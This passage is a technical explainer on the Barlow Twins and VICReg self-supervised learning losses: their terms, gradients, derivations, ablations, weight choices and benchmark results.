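The first sum, the invariance term, is zero when every standardised dimension has the same values in both views. The second sum, the redundancy term, is zero when no dimension of one view correlates with a different dimension of the other. Zbontar and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda = 0.005$, and found that accuracy did not depend strongly on the exact value.

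The diagonal is another form of the squared distance from the previous section. For standardised features, the average of $(\hat z^A_{b,i} - \hat z^B_{b,i})^2$ over the batch equals $2(1-\mathcal{C}_{ii})$. But Barlow Twins fixes the variance before measuring this distance, so shrinking the embeddings does not reduce it.

We can apply the loss to the four-sample batches from the first section, assuming at first that both views of each sample have the same embedding:

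| Batch | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four spread-out points | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Copied feature | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.01 |
| Copied feature, axes rotated by 45 degrees | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Spread-out points, but the second feature changes sign between views in the first two samples | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

The copied feature adds $0.005 \times (1^2 + 1^2) = 0.01$ to the loss. After the rotation, the second feature is zero for every sample, so its correlations are undefined. The table lists them as 0, the value a program computes if it adds a small constant to the denominator. The points still lie on a line, but the loss is a hundred times higher. Barlow Twins penalises a flat direction in either orientation, but through a different term of the loss.

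In two dimensions, redundancy adds little to the loss compared with disagreement between views. With 8,192 dimensions, it adds more. Each diagonal entry shares its row with 8,191 off-diagonal ones, so at $\lambda = 0.005$ the off-diagonal entries have $8{,}191 \times 0.005 \approx 41$ times the weight of the diagonal for equal squared errors. A constant embedding would have a loss of 8,192, one for each diagonal entry, while an embedding whose features were all copies of a single feature would have a loss of about 335,500. At 256 dimensions, the same $\lambda$ gives the off-diagonal entries only about 1.3 times the weight of the diagonal. Zbontar and colleagues found that wider embeddings improved accuracy, but they kept $\lambda$ fixed, so the relative weight of the two terms changed along with the width.

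### What each term does to the embeddings

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Siamese Self-Supervised Learning via A Unified Gradient Framework*, derived the gradient of each term. For feature $k$ of one sample's first view, it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat z^A_{b,k}} = \frac{2}{n}\Big[-(1-\mathcal{C}_{kk})\,\hat z^B_{b,k} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j\neq k} \mathcal{C}_{kj}\,\hat z^B_{b,j}\Big].$$

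Gradient descent moves the feature in the opposite direction, so the invariance term adds a little of the same feature from the other view, and adds less as the two views come to agree. The redundancy term subtracts a little of every other feature that correlates with feature $k$, in proportion to the correlation, so feature $k$ loses the part that repeats them.

Tao and colleagues found that the diagonal entries stay close to one another during training, so they replaced the varying factor in front of the gradient's first term with a constant 0.1, which implies correlations of about 0.9. ImageNet accuracy did not fall (69.7%, against 69.0% with the original gradient). A diagonal entry of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the loss. In an embedding with 8,192 dimensions, the off-diagonal entries in one row would together add as much if their typical size were only 0.016, which suggests how strongly the loss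 decorrelates the features.

When two features are identical, the penalty is at its highest, but the gradient that reaches the raw embeddings is zero. This is because subtracting one feature from the other only shrinks it, and standardisation undoes the shrinking. The state is unstable because the penalty, $2\lambda\cos^2\theta$ for a correlation of $\cos\theta$, falls as soon as $\theta$ differs from zero. Its slope is proportional to $\sin 2\theta$. At a correlation of 0.99, the slope is 28% of its maximum, which it reaches at a correlation of 0.71. Exact copies are unlikely because networks start from random weights, but near-copies separate slowly at first.

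Barlow Twins estimates these correlations from one batch and then squares them. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) points out that this makes the batch gradient a biased estimate of the full-dataset gradient, so batch size matters even though the method does not compare samples with one another.

### Shrinking before standardisation

A weakness of standardisation is that the loss does not control the scale of the raw embeddings. Multiplying them all by 0.001 leaves the loss unchanged. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) reports that the raw embeddings in Barlow Twins can shrink until they are constant to numerical precision. The standard deviation in the denominator is then close to zero, and training can become unstable.

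The practical remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator. Hua and colleagues' experiments might make this look dangerous, since a constant of 0.1 in batch normalisation was enough to bring collapse back. But they minimised a squared distance, which falls when the features shrink. In Barlow Twins the diagonal has a target of 1. Suppose the program adds $\epsilon$ to the variance before taking the square root. A feature with raw variance $v$ then has a diagonal entry of at most $v/(v+\epsilon)$, and its share of the invariance term is at least

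$$\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{v+\epsilon}\Big)^2 .$$

This is 0.0001 if $v = 99\epsilon$, 0.25 if $v = \epsilon$, and 1 if $v = 0$. The constant both prevents division by zero and makes the loss rise once the variance is nearly as small as $\epsilon$. Shrinking the variance also reduces the off-diagonal entries, but as long as the two views agree at all, a little variance always gives a lower loss than none. Bardes and colleagues preferred to drop standardisation and put the variance directly into the loss.

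### The derivation from the information bottleneck

Zbontar and colleagues justify their loss with the *information bottleneck*, a principle for choosing a representation that keeps information about one variable and discards the rest. Let $X$ be the original image, $Y$ a view of it and $Z$ the embedding of that view. A good embedding should contain much information about the image but little about the particular crop and colours. As a quantity to minimise, this is

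$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X),$$

where $\beta$ sets the trade-off. The *mutual information* $I(Z;X) = H(Z) - H(Z|X)$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Z$, and the *entropy* $H$ measures that uncertainty.

The next steps are exact if we treat the embedding as having finitely many possible values. The network is deterministic, so the view fixes the embedding and $H(Z|Y) = 0$. Writing out both terms and dividing by $\beta$ gives

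$$H(Z|X) \;-\; \frac{\beta-1}{\beta}\, H(Z).$$

The first term measures how much the embedding varies between views of one image, and the second measures how much it varies overall. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, overall variation brings no benefit and a constant embedding is optimal, so Zbontar and colleagues consider only larger values.

From here on they approximate. A batch is far too small to estimate the entropy of a high-dimensional variable, so they assume that the embeddings are Gaussian. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix. Up to constants, the quantity becomes

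$$\mathbb{E}_X \log\big|C_{Z|X}\big| \;-\; \frac{\beta-1}{\beta}\,\log\big|C_Z\big| .$$

Real embeddings need not be Gaussian, and this formula cannot register any dependence between features that leaves their covariance at zero.

Barlow Twins then replaces the second log-determinant with the sum of squared correlations. After standardisation, the determinant of the correlation matrix is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all the correlations between different features are zero. Both penalties therefore have the same optimum. They are also nearly equal for weak correlations. For two features with correlation $\rho$, the negative log-determinant is $-\log(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0.01005 at $\rho = 0.1$, compared with $\rho^2 = 0.01$. They differ more at strong correlations. At $\rho = 0.9$ the values are 1.66 and 0.81, and for an exact copy they are infinity and 1. The sum of squares therefore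 penalises a completely collapsed direction much less.

That leniency is useful in practice, because a batch of 2,048 samples cannot vary in all 8,192 dimensions. At least 6,145 eigenvalues of the batch covariance are therefore zero, and the log-determinant is minus infinity whatever the network does. *Explicit Mutual Information Maximization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) identifies this problem, along with the cost and instability of computing large determinants, and also uses a series expansion. *Self-Supervised Learning with an Information Maximization Criterion* (2022) instead keeps the log-determinant and makes it finite by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Zbontar and colleagues say only that optimising the determinants directly did not give them competitive results.

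The formula also uses correlations between features of the same view (auto-correlation), whereas Barlow Twins uses correlations between views (cross-correlation). The two are nearly equal when both views produce similar features, but otherwise cross-correlation can miss redundancy. For example, if two features are identical but depend only on the random crop, which differs between views, their auto-correlation is 1 but their cross-correlation is 0 on average. The invariance term penalises such features heavily, which may be why Zbontar and colleagues found little difference in performance between the two versions.

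Finally, the derivation replaces $\log|C_{Z|X}|$ with the invariance term, again because both are lowest when the views agree perfectly. Sharing an optimum is a rather weak connection, though, because training trades off the invariance and redundancy-reduction terms and, with diagonal entries near 0.9, does not reach the optimum of the invariance term. The trade-off depends on the shape of the penalties away from their optima, which the derivation does not preserve. The derivation therefore gives a good reason for having these two terms but not for their exact form.

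Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, reached a similar loss by a different route. They started from a lower bound on the information that the two embeddings share:

$$I(Z^A;Z^B) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{same image}}[T] \;-\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\big[e^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is a function that scores how well two embeddings match. They chose the dot product for $T$ and kept only the mean and variance of the scores in the second term. The mean vanishes because the features are centred. The variance consists of products of auto-correlations, which Sabby and colleagues approximate by squared cross-correlations. Apart from constants and weights, they obtain

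$$-\sum_i \mathcal{C}_{ii} + \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\mathcal{C}_{ij}^2 .$$

The diagonal terms enter linearly here rather than squared, so their gradient does not shrink as the views come to agree. Tao and colleagues' experiment with a fixed factor of 0.1 comes close to testing this version and suggests that the square is not essential. Sabby and colleagues also caution that more shared information does not necessarily make a better representation. Any invertible transformation of the features preserves the information, but a linear probe may no longer be able to separate the classes.

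### Results in 2021 and since

Zbontar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels for 1,000 passes, which took about 124 hours on 32 GPUs. They then trained a linear probe on the frozen representations. In a separate test they fine-tuned the whole network with labels for only 1% or 10% of the images. They compared their results with published figures, including those of SwAV, which trains the network to assign both views of an image to the same cluster:

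| Method | Linear probe | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 76.5% | 25.4% | 56.4% |
| SimCLR | 69.3% | 48.3% | 65.6% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 53.2% | 68.8% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 53.9% | 70.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 55.0% | 69.7% |

The supervised network used all the labels for the first column but only the stated share for the other two. Barlow Twins was a little behind BYOL and SwAV on the linear probe but had the best result with 1% of the labels. On the Places-205 scene dataset, a linear classifier reached 54.1% accuracy with Barlow Twins features, compared with 53.2% with features from supervised training.

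Differences in training recipes exaggerate the gaps between losses in published results. Tao and colleagues trained several methods for 100 epochs with the same settings, including a moving-average target network. Barlow Twins reached 69.0%, SimCLR and VICReg 70.0%, and BYOL 70.3%. The gap between SimCLR and BYOL was 0.3 points, compared with five points in the table above.

On smaller datasets, even the ranking of the methods varies between studies. Using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Hua and colleagues measured 62.8% accuracy for Barlow Twins and 59.3% for BYOL, while Sabby and colleagues measured 51.9% for Barlow Twins and 63.1% for BYOL. The training settings evidently matter more than the choice between these two losses.

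Researchers still use Barlow Twins where they have few alternatives. *Representation learning of human cortical folding to reveal long lasting neurodevelopmental signatures* (2026) applies it to brain images, with views designed for the folds of the cortex. SimCLR would need pairs of clearly different brains to push apart, which are hard to define without clear classes. Barlow Twins explicitly constrains the covariance of the features, while BYOL and SimSiam prevent collapse only implicitly.

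### Removing parts of the method

For their ablations, Zbontar and colleagues trained for 300 passes instead of 1,000 and measured the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.4% |
| Invariance term only | 57.3% |
| Redundancy term only | 0.1% |
| No batch normalisation inside the projector | 71.2% |
| Same, and covariance instead of correlation in the loss | 53.4% |
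| Each embedding also scaled to length 1 | 69.8% |
| Cross-entropy form of the loss | 63.3% |
| With a stop-gradient | 70.5% |
| With a predictor | 70.2% |
| With a stop-gradient and a predictor | 61.3% |

With only the redundancy term, accuracy is no better than guessing, because nothing rewards agreement between the views. An encoder can bring every entry of the cross-correlation matrix to zero with features that describe only the random crop and colours, not the object.

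With only the invariance term, the probe still reaches 57.3%, because standardisation prevents the complete collapse described in the previous section. A constant feature has no variance, so it cannot have a correlation of 1 with anything. But all 8,192 features may be copies of one feature on which the views agree. Hua and colleagues' network with variance fixed at 1 ended up in this state, and there too accuracy was about 14 points lower without decorrelation. *From Canonical Correlation Analysis to Self-supervised Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same roles for normalisation and decorrelation in a related method for graphs.

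Barlow Twins performs almost as well without batch normalisation inside the projector, but it needs standardisation in the loss. Replacing correlation with covariance lowered accuracy by nearly 18 points. For a correlation, a diagonal target of 1 means perfect agreement between views, but Bardes and colleagues call the same target arbitrary for a covariance. A feature with variance 2 in each view and a correlation of 0.5 between views has a covariance of 1, so the network can satisfy the invariance term by increasing the variance of features that do not fully agree.

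The small drop in accuracy from scaling embeddings to length 1 may be due to tuning. When Tao and colleagues replaced standardisation with this scaling and retuned the weight of the redundancy term, they got 70.0% accuracy, compared with 69.7% with standardisation.

The last three rows add the stop-gradient and predictor of BYOL and SimSiam, separately and then together. Each alone lowers Barlow Twins' accuracy by only about one point, but together they lower it by ten. Zbontar and colleagues do not explain why the combination is so much worse. Barlow Twins is also sensitive to another kind of asymmetry. When Bardes and colleagues gave the two views networks with separate weights, its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 64.2% after 100 passes, while VICReg lost only 2.1 points. They attribute the difference to the cross-correlation matrix, which works best when the two networks' outputs have similar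 statistics. VICReg regularises each network's output separately.

### Dependence on the augmentations

Zbontar and colleagues removed the random image alterations one after another and found that Barlow Twins lost accuracy much as SimCLR does, whereas BYOL was more robust. The Barlow Twins loss requires many uncorrelated features on which the views agree, but it does not specify which ones. If cropping is the only alteration, for example, both views have similar colours, so features that describe colour satisfy the loss as well as features that describe the object. Random colour changes make the colour features differ between views.

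Zbontar and colleagues concede that this can be seen as a disadvantage, but they also argue that it lets the user control what the network learns to ignore by choosing the alterations, while the invariances that BYOL learns seem to depend much less on that choice. This control is an advantage only if the user knows which differences are irrelevant. The researchers who studied cortical folding knew this and built it into their views, but users may not know it for an unfamiliar kind of data.

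### Low loss and useless embeddings

Even with good augmentations, a low loss does not guarantee a good representation. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) considers networks flexible enough to map a finite set of training inputs to any outputs. Requiring zero mean and an identity covariance matrix excludes a constant output, but it leaves other trivial solutions. For example, given 2,048 images and two features, a network could send three images to the corners of an equilateral triangle, each about 37 units from the origin, and all the others to the origin. Both features would then have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation. If both views of each image go to the same point, the Barlow Twins loss over the whole set is zero, yet 2,045 images have the same embedding.

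This particular solution often has a high loss when training uses small batches. A random batch of 256 of these images misses all three exceptions about two times in three, which leaves both features constant and gives a loss of 2. But a network that memorises a random point for every image, drawn from a distribution with uncorrelated features, would have a loss close to zero in most large batches as well, and its embedding would contain nothing about what the images show. The probe results show that trained networks do not behave like this. The loss alone cannot explain why, so the architecture, the augmentations and the course of training must also contribute.

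*Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) gives a milder example from real training. It compares small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the Barlow Twins loss, either all layers at once or one layer at a time. Across most of the range, networks with lower loss had higher accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, but this relation did not hold at the lowest losses. In the four-layer networks at 32 times the basic width, training one layer at a time gave both higher loss and higher accuracy than training all layers together.

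## How does VICReg keep variance and remove covariance?

VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) is named after the three terms in its loss. It replaces the standardisation step of Barlow Twins with a loss term that penalises low variance. Bardes and colleagues adapted the redundancy penalty from Barlow Twins by computing it within each view instead of between the two views.

### The three terms

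Let $Z$ and $Z'$ contain the embeddings of the two views of a batch, with $n$ samples and $d$ dimensions. The invariance term is the mean squared distance between the views:

$$s(Z,Z') = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert z_b - z'_b\rVert^2 .$$

The variance term is an average over dimensions, computed for each view:

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_i+\epsilon}\Big), \qquad \epsilon = 0.0001 .$$

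A penalty of this shape is a *hinge*. It is positive while a feature's standard deviation is below 1, and zero above that, so a feature may spread as widely as it likes at no cost. The covariance term adds up the squares of the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, again for each view:

$$c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2 .$$

VICReg divides by $n-1$ when it computes variances and covariances. With the default weights of 25, 25 and 1, the loss is

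$$\mathcal{L} = 25\,s(Z,Z') + 25\,\frac{v(Z)+v(Z')}{2} + 1\,\big[c(Z)+c(Z')\big].$$

These formulas follow the official code, which differs from the VICReg paper. *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (Dizayee, 2026) compares the two. The VICReg paper sums the squared distance over the dimensions and adds the variance penalties of the two views, while the code takes the mean in both cases. The weights 25, 25 and 1 are the code's weights. Using them with the paper's formula would make the invariance term 8,192 times larger in an embedding of 8,192 dimensions, easily enough to overwhelm the variance term.

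### Shrinking as an escape from the covariance term

The batch with the copied feature, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), shows why a covariance penalty must be paired with a penalty on low variance. With a divisor of $n-1 = 3$, both variances and the covariance are 4/3. The standard deviations are about 1.15, so the hinge is zero. The covariance term is $\tfrac12\,[(4/3)^2 + (4/3)^2] \approx 1.78$ for each view.

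The network could lower this penalty by making the features different. It could also divide every embedding by ten, which leaves the second feature an exact copy of the first:

| Batch | Variance term per view | Covariance term per view | Total loss if the views agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied feature | 0 | 1.78 | 3.56 |
| Copied feature, shrunk tenfold | 0.88 | 0.00018 | 22.10 |
| Four spread-out points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

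Shrinking the embeddings tenfold reduces the covariance term by a factor of 10,000, because covariance falls with the square of the scale and the penalty squares the covariance. This would be an easy way to reduce the loss without the hinge, which makes the loss rise sixfold instead.

In a wide embedding the hinge has a harder task. Suppose all 8,192 features are copies of one feature with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the views agree. Each feature then has a covariance of $\sigma^2$ with 8,191 others, and the loss is roughly

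$$25\,(1-\sigma) + 2\times 8{,}191\,\sigma^4 .$$

When all the features are copies of one another, VICReg's loss is lowest at a standard deviation of about 0.07. The loss there is 23.6, compared with 24.75 for complete collapse and more than 16,000 at a standard deviation of 1. Minimising even VICReg's loss therefore shrinks copied features a long way, although the hinge keeps them from reaching zero. Only new, uncorrelated features can reduce the loss much further.

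### Why the hinge uses the standard deviation

A hinge on the variance, $\max(0, 1-\mathrm{Var}_i)$, would also be 1 for a constant feature and 0 for a feature of unit variance. Bardes and colleagues nevertheless call the standard deviation crucial. Their reason is the gradient. For a feature below the threshold, the derivatives with respect to one sample's value are

$$\text{variance:}\;\; -\frac{2\,(z_{b,i}-\mu_i)}{d(n-1)}, \qquad \text{standard deviation:}\;\; -\frac{1}{d(n-1)}\,\frac{z_{b,i}-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_i+\epsilon}} .$$

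Both push the sample away from the mean. The first push is proportional to the sample's distance from the mean, so it fades as the feature shrinks. The second divides that distance by the feature's own spread and stays nearly constant until the spread is close to $\sqrt\epsilon = 0.01$. For a sample one standard deviation from the mean, leaving out the common factor $1/(d(n-1))$, the sizes are:

| Standard deviation of the feature | Push from the variance hinge | Push from the standard-deviation hinge |
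|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

A fading push does not by itself imply collapse, though, because the pull of the invariance term fades too. To see which one wins, consider a single feature with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both views and correlation $\rho$ between them. Give the invariance term a weight of 1 and the hinge a weight of $w$ for each view. With a hinge on the variance, the feature's share of the loss is proportional to

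$$2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2 + 2w\,(1-\sigma^2) = 2w + 2\,(1-\rho-w)\,\sigma^2 .$$

If $w$ is greater than $1-\rho$, the feature grows to the threshold. If $w$ is smaller, it shrinks to zero from any starting point. With a hinge on the standard deviation and $\epsilon = 0$, the share is

$$2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2 + 2w\,(1-\sigma),$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = w/(2(1-\rho))$, or at 1 if that value exceeds 1. A weak hinge then gives a small feature, but never a constant one.

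The constant $\epsilon$ makes collapse possible again at very low weights. Once the spread is well below 0.01, the denominator in the gradient is nearly constant, and the standard-deviation hinge behaves like a variance hinge that is $1/(2\sqrt\epsilon) = 50$ times stronger. In this one-feature model, it should therefore fail at a weight 50 times lower than the variance hinge does.

Dizayee appears to have been the first to test this argument experimentally. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with each hinge, varying only the hinge's weight and running each setting three times. With the variance hinge, the network collapsed at weights up to 0.35 and trained from 0.4. With the standard-deviation hinge, it collapsed at 0.003 and trained at 0.01, so the weight needed to avoid collapse was between 35 and 130 times lower. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.01 should cut the standard-deviation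 hinge's advantage from 50-fold to fivefold. Its threshold rose about tenfold, as predicted, but Dizayee tested this with only one run per weight.

At a weight of 1, however, the two hinges tied, with probe accuracies of 89.53% and 89.58%. At VICReg's default ratios, which correspond to a weight of 0.5 here, the standard-deviation hinge was ahead by about half a point. "Crucial" is therefore too strong for this setting, where using the standard deviation mainly makes the method more tolerant of a badly chosen weight. Nobody has repeated the comparison on ImageNet, where the thresholds may differ.

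In the same runs, a network with a hinge weight just above the threshold can look collapsed for a long time before it starts to learn. This takes about 35 passes for the variance hinge at a weight of 0.4 and about 50 for the standard-deviation hinge at 0.01. Someone who stopped such a run early would wrongly record it as a collapse.

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VISReg*, apply the gradient argument to SIGReg, a newer regulariser based on random projections. In their simulations with shrinking embeddings, SIGReg's gradient vanishes as the embeddings collapse. Their method therefore keeps a term on the standard deviation, $(1-\sigma_i)^2$, whose gradient, like that of VICReg's hinge, approaches a nonzero constant during collapse. Unlike the hinge, this term also penalises features that spread too widely.

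### How much redundancy the optimum contains

The invariance and covariance terms can conflict. Some features agree between views better than others, and repeating a reliable feature may give a lower loss than adding an unreliable one. Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells (2023) proved in *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA* that a linear encoder that minimises the VICReg loss selects the directions with the highest correlation between views, as does canonical correlation analysis, a classical method for finding what two sets of measurements share. But the encoder may use fewer directions than the embedding has dimensions. If the covariance weight is low enough, the best solution fills the remaining dimensions with copies of the directions already selected.

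A small example gives an idea of the amounts. Suppose the inputs offer two independent signals with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 between views, and the embedding has two dimensions. With VICReg's default weights, all the solutions below have unit variance, so the hinge is zero:

| Embedding | Invariance part of the loss | Covariance part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for each signal | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
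| Two copies of the better signal | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Two mixtures, 30 degrees either side of the better signal | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The mixtures are VICReg's best solution here, but they are partly redundant because they have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The optimal correlation is 6.25 times the difference between the two signals' reliability. When that difference is 0.16, the correlation reaches 1 and one mixture is an exact copy of the other.

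Each added copy increases the covariance penalty by more than the last, because it covaries with all the earlier ones. A wide embedding made mostly of copies would therefore have a larger penalty than this example might suggest. Chapman and colleagues' proof also concerns linear encoders and averages over the whole data source. They extend it to deep networks that end in a linear layer, where the optimum may again have low rank. For Barlow Twins they reach the same conclusion, partly by proof and partly by numerical experiment.

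Some redundancy may be desirable. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026), which applies VICReg to models of quantum fields on a lattice, sets the covariance weight to zero so that the embeddings can concentrate in fewer dimensions when the data have a simpler structure. The variance term still prevents a constant output.

### Choosing the weights

Bardes and colleagues tested combinations of weights on ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 for 100 passes each time:

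| Covariance weight | Invariance weight | Variance weight | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 68.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 68.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 68.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 68.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 57.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Collapse |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 25 | 0 | Collapse |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | Collapse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Collapse |

Without the variance term, the network collapses with or without the covariance term, because shrinking all embeddings to a constant also makes their covariance zero. The invariance and variance terms together give 57.5% accuracy, about the same as Barlow Twins without its redundancy term. Adding the covariance term raises accuracy by 11 points.

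The "collapse" with an invariance weight of zero is probably a different kind. A variance weight of 25 should keep the embeddings apart, but nothing makes the two views' embeddings agree, so the features need not describe anything the views share. Bardes and colleagues write only that the network cannot learn good representations without the invariance term.

The failure with all three weights at 1 is more surprising, since the network trains if the covariance weight is 0. The calculation with 8,192 copies suggests a reason. A freshly initialised network tends to have strongly correlated features, and shrinking them quickly reduces the covariance term. Lowering the variance weight from 25 to 1 moves the best size for a set of copies from 0.07 to about 0.025, closer to the range where the hinge has little effect. Bardes and colleagues don't explain the failure, but they report that training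 was stable when the invariance and variance weights were equal and larger than the covariance weight. As long as this held, their exact value made little difference. The default weights also worked well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

VICReg's accuracy can depend heavily on its loss weights. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, searched over settings for VICReg and SIGReg on CIFAR-10. The best networks reached 90.12% accuracy with VICReg and 91.02% with SIGReg, but the averages over the search were 84.90% and 89.22%. VICReg's worst setting, with very large variance and covariance weights, was no better than guessing. SIGReg also has bad settings (its accuracy fell to 27.20% when its weight was too small), but it has only one weight to tune, while VICReg has two.

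The weights may matter less when another loss already separates the classes. *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC* (2026) adds the variance and covariance terms to a particle-collision classifier that learns from labels and needs no invariance term. A score on which 1 is perfect varied by only about 0.003 across all the weights compared.

### Accuracy and normalisation

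With the default weights and 1,000 passes through ImageNet, VICReg's results are nearly identical to those of Barlow Twins. Both reach 73.2% with a linear probe, and VICReg is 0.2 points behind after fine-tuning with either 1% or 10% of the labels. On other datasets, VICReg is slightly worse at locating objects but slightly better at classifying scenes and species. For example, it scores 47.0% against 46.5% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Three VICReg runs from different random starts differed by less than 0.1 points on the probe, so the method is repeatable once good weights have been found.

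Larger encoders helped VICReg less than they helped BYOL. BYOL scored 1.1 points higher than VICReg with a standard ResNet-50 and 2.3 points higher with a double-width ResNet-200 (79.6% versus 77.3%).

The benefit of VICReg's explicit variance term therefore lies less in accuracy than in what it makes unnecessary. Unlike Barlow Twins, VICReg does not need standardisation in its loss. Bardes and colleagues tested it with several kinds of normalisation, again with 100 passes:

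| Version | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 68.6% |
| Embeddings standardised over the batch | 68.4% |
| No batch normalisation inside the projector | 67.4% |
| Embeddings scaled to length 1 | 65.1% |

Standardising the embeddings turns covariances into correlations and makes almost no difference. Bardes and colleagues suggest that the wider range of the raw covariances makes training a little easier, but a gap of 0.2 points is weak evidence for that. Scaling to length 1 does more harm. The squares of a vector's $d$ entries then add up to 1, so the features' standard deviations can average at most about $1/\sqrt d$. Bardes and colleagues lowered the hinge's threshold to this value, so every feature has to reach the maximum possible spread at once. Batch normalisation inside the projector still helps, but VICReg works without it.

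### Adding the penalties to BYOL and SimSiam

Bardes and colleagues also added VICReg's penalties to BYOL and SimSiam, with a weight of 1 for variance and 0.01 for covariance, and then removed parts of SimSiam:

| Method | No penalty | Variance | Variance and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 69.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| SimSiam | 67.9% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| SimSiam without batch normalisation | 35.1% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
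| Same, and without the predictor | Collapse | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| VICReg | Collapse | 57.5% | 68.6% |
| VICReg with a predictor | Collapse | 57.1% | 68.7% |

Adding the variance term to the complete methods improves them little. BYOL's gain of 0.9 points after 100 passes shrinks to 0.2 after 1,000, so the term seems to speed up training more than it improves the final result. Bardes and colleagues suspect that BYOL and SimSiam collapse very slowly and that the variance term prevents this, but the small gain after long training does not suggest that such a collapse does much damage.

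The versions of SimSiam with components removed benefit far more. Without batch normalisation, the variance term alone raises accuracy from 35.1% to 67.3%, almost the level of the full method. When the predictor is also removed, the variance term prevents collapse but leaves accuracy at 56.8%, and adding the covariance term raises it to 66.1%. Among these versions of SimSiam, the covariance term helps only when the predictor is missing. In VICReg, which has no stop-gradient, it adds more than 11 points even with a predictor. Both results fit the theories in which a predictor and a stop-gradient together equalise the variance of all directions, and so partly decorrelate the features. Bardes and colleagues measured the average correlation between features of the representation directly and found it much lower in ordinary BYOL and SimSiam than in VICReg without its covariance term.

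VICReg does not need a predictor when its own penalties are in place. Adding one changed accuracy by 0.1 points after 100 training epochs and made no difference after 1,000.

VICReg's variance and covariance terms do not always work in newer architectures. *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2024) proposes adding them to I-JEPA to prevent collapse. De Melo Costa and colleagues tried a different version, with the terms weighted in their original ratio, and training became unstable in both runs. The probe reached 2.6% and 6.2%, compared with 25.2% for I-JEPA alone. Weights that suit two views and a symmetric loss evidently do not suit a model with a predictor and a slow-moving target.

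### Regularising each branch separately

VICReg processes the two views with two networks, called *branches*. In most experiments the branches share all their weights, but VICReg does not require this. Its variance and covariance terms are computed separately for each branch, and only the invariance term connects them. The branches can therefore have different weights, architectures or kinds of input, provided their embeddings have the same number of dimensions. BYOL does not allow this because its target network's weights are a moving average of the other network's weights.

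Barlow Twins can run with different branches too, but its cross-correlation matrix suits branches with similar outputs. Bardes and colleagues compared the methods after 100 passes through ImageNet:

| Branches | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 twice, shared weights | 64.4% | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-50 twice, separate weights | 63.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 63.9% | 65.3% | 68.1% |
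| ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.2% |

VICReg scores 2.3 to 2.8 points higher than Barlow Twins when the branches differ, but the two score about the same with shared weights. SimCLR's score drops least when the branches differ, though it starts lower. VICReg still does best with shared weights, so separate branches are useful mainly when the data require them.

Pictures and captions are such a case. Bardes and colleagues trained one branch on images from COCO, a dataset of photographs with written descriptions, and the other on the captions. The test is to find the right partner among 5,000 images and their captions. The baseline is *VSE++* (2017), a contrastive method that concentrates on the most confusable wrong partner in each batch. The table gives the share of searches in which the first result was correct:

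| Method | Finding a caption for an image | Finding an image for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| VSE++ | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 42.9% | 31.4% |
| VICReg | 45.2% | 33.6% |

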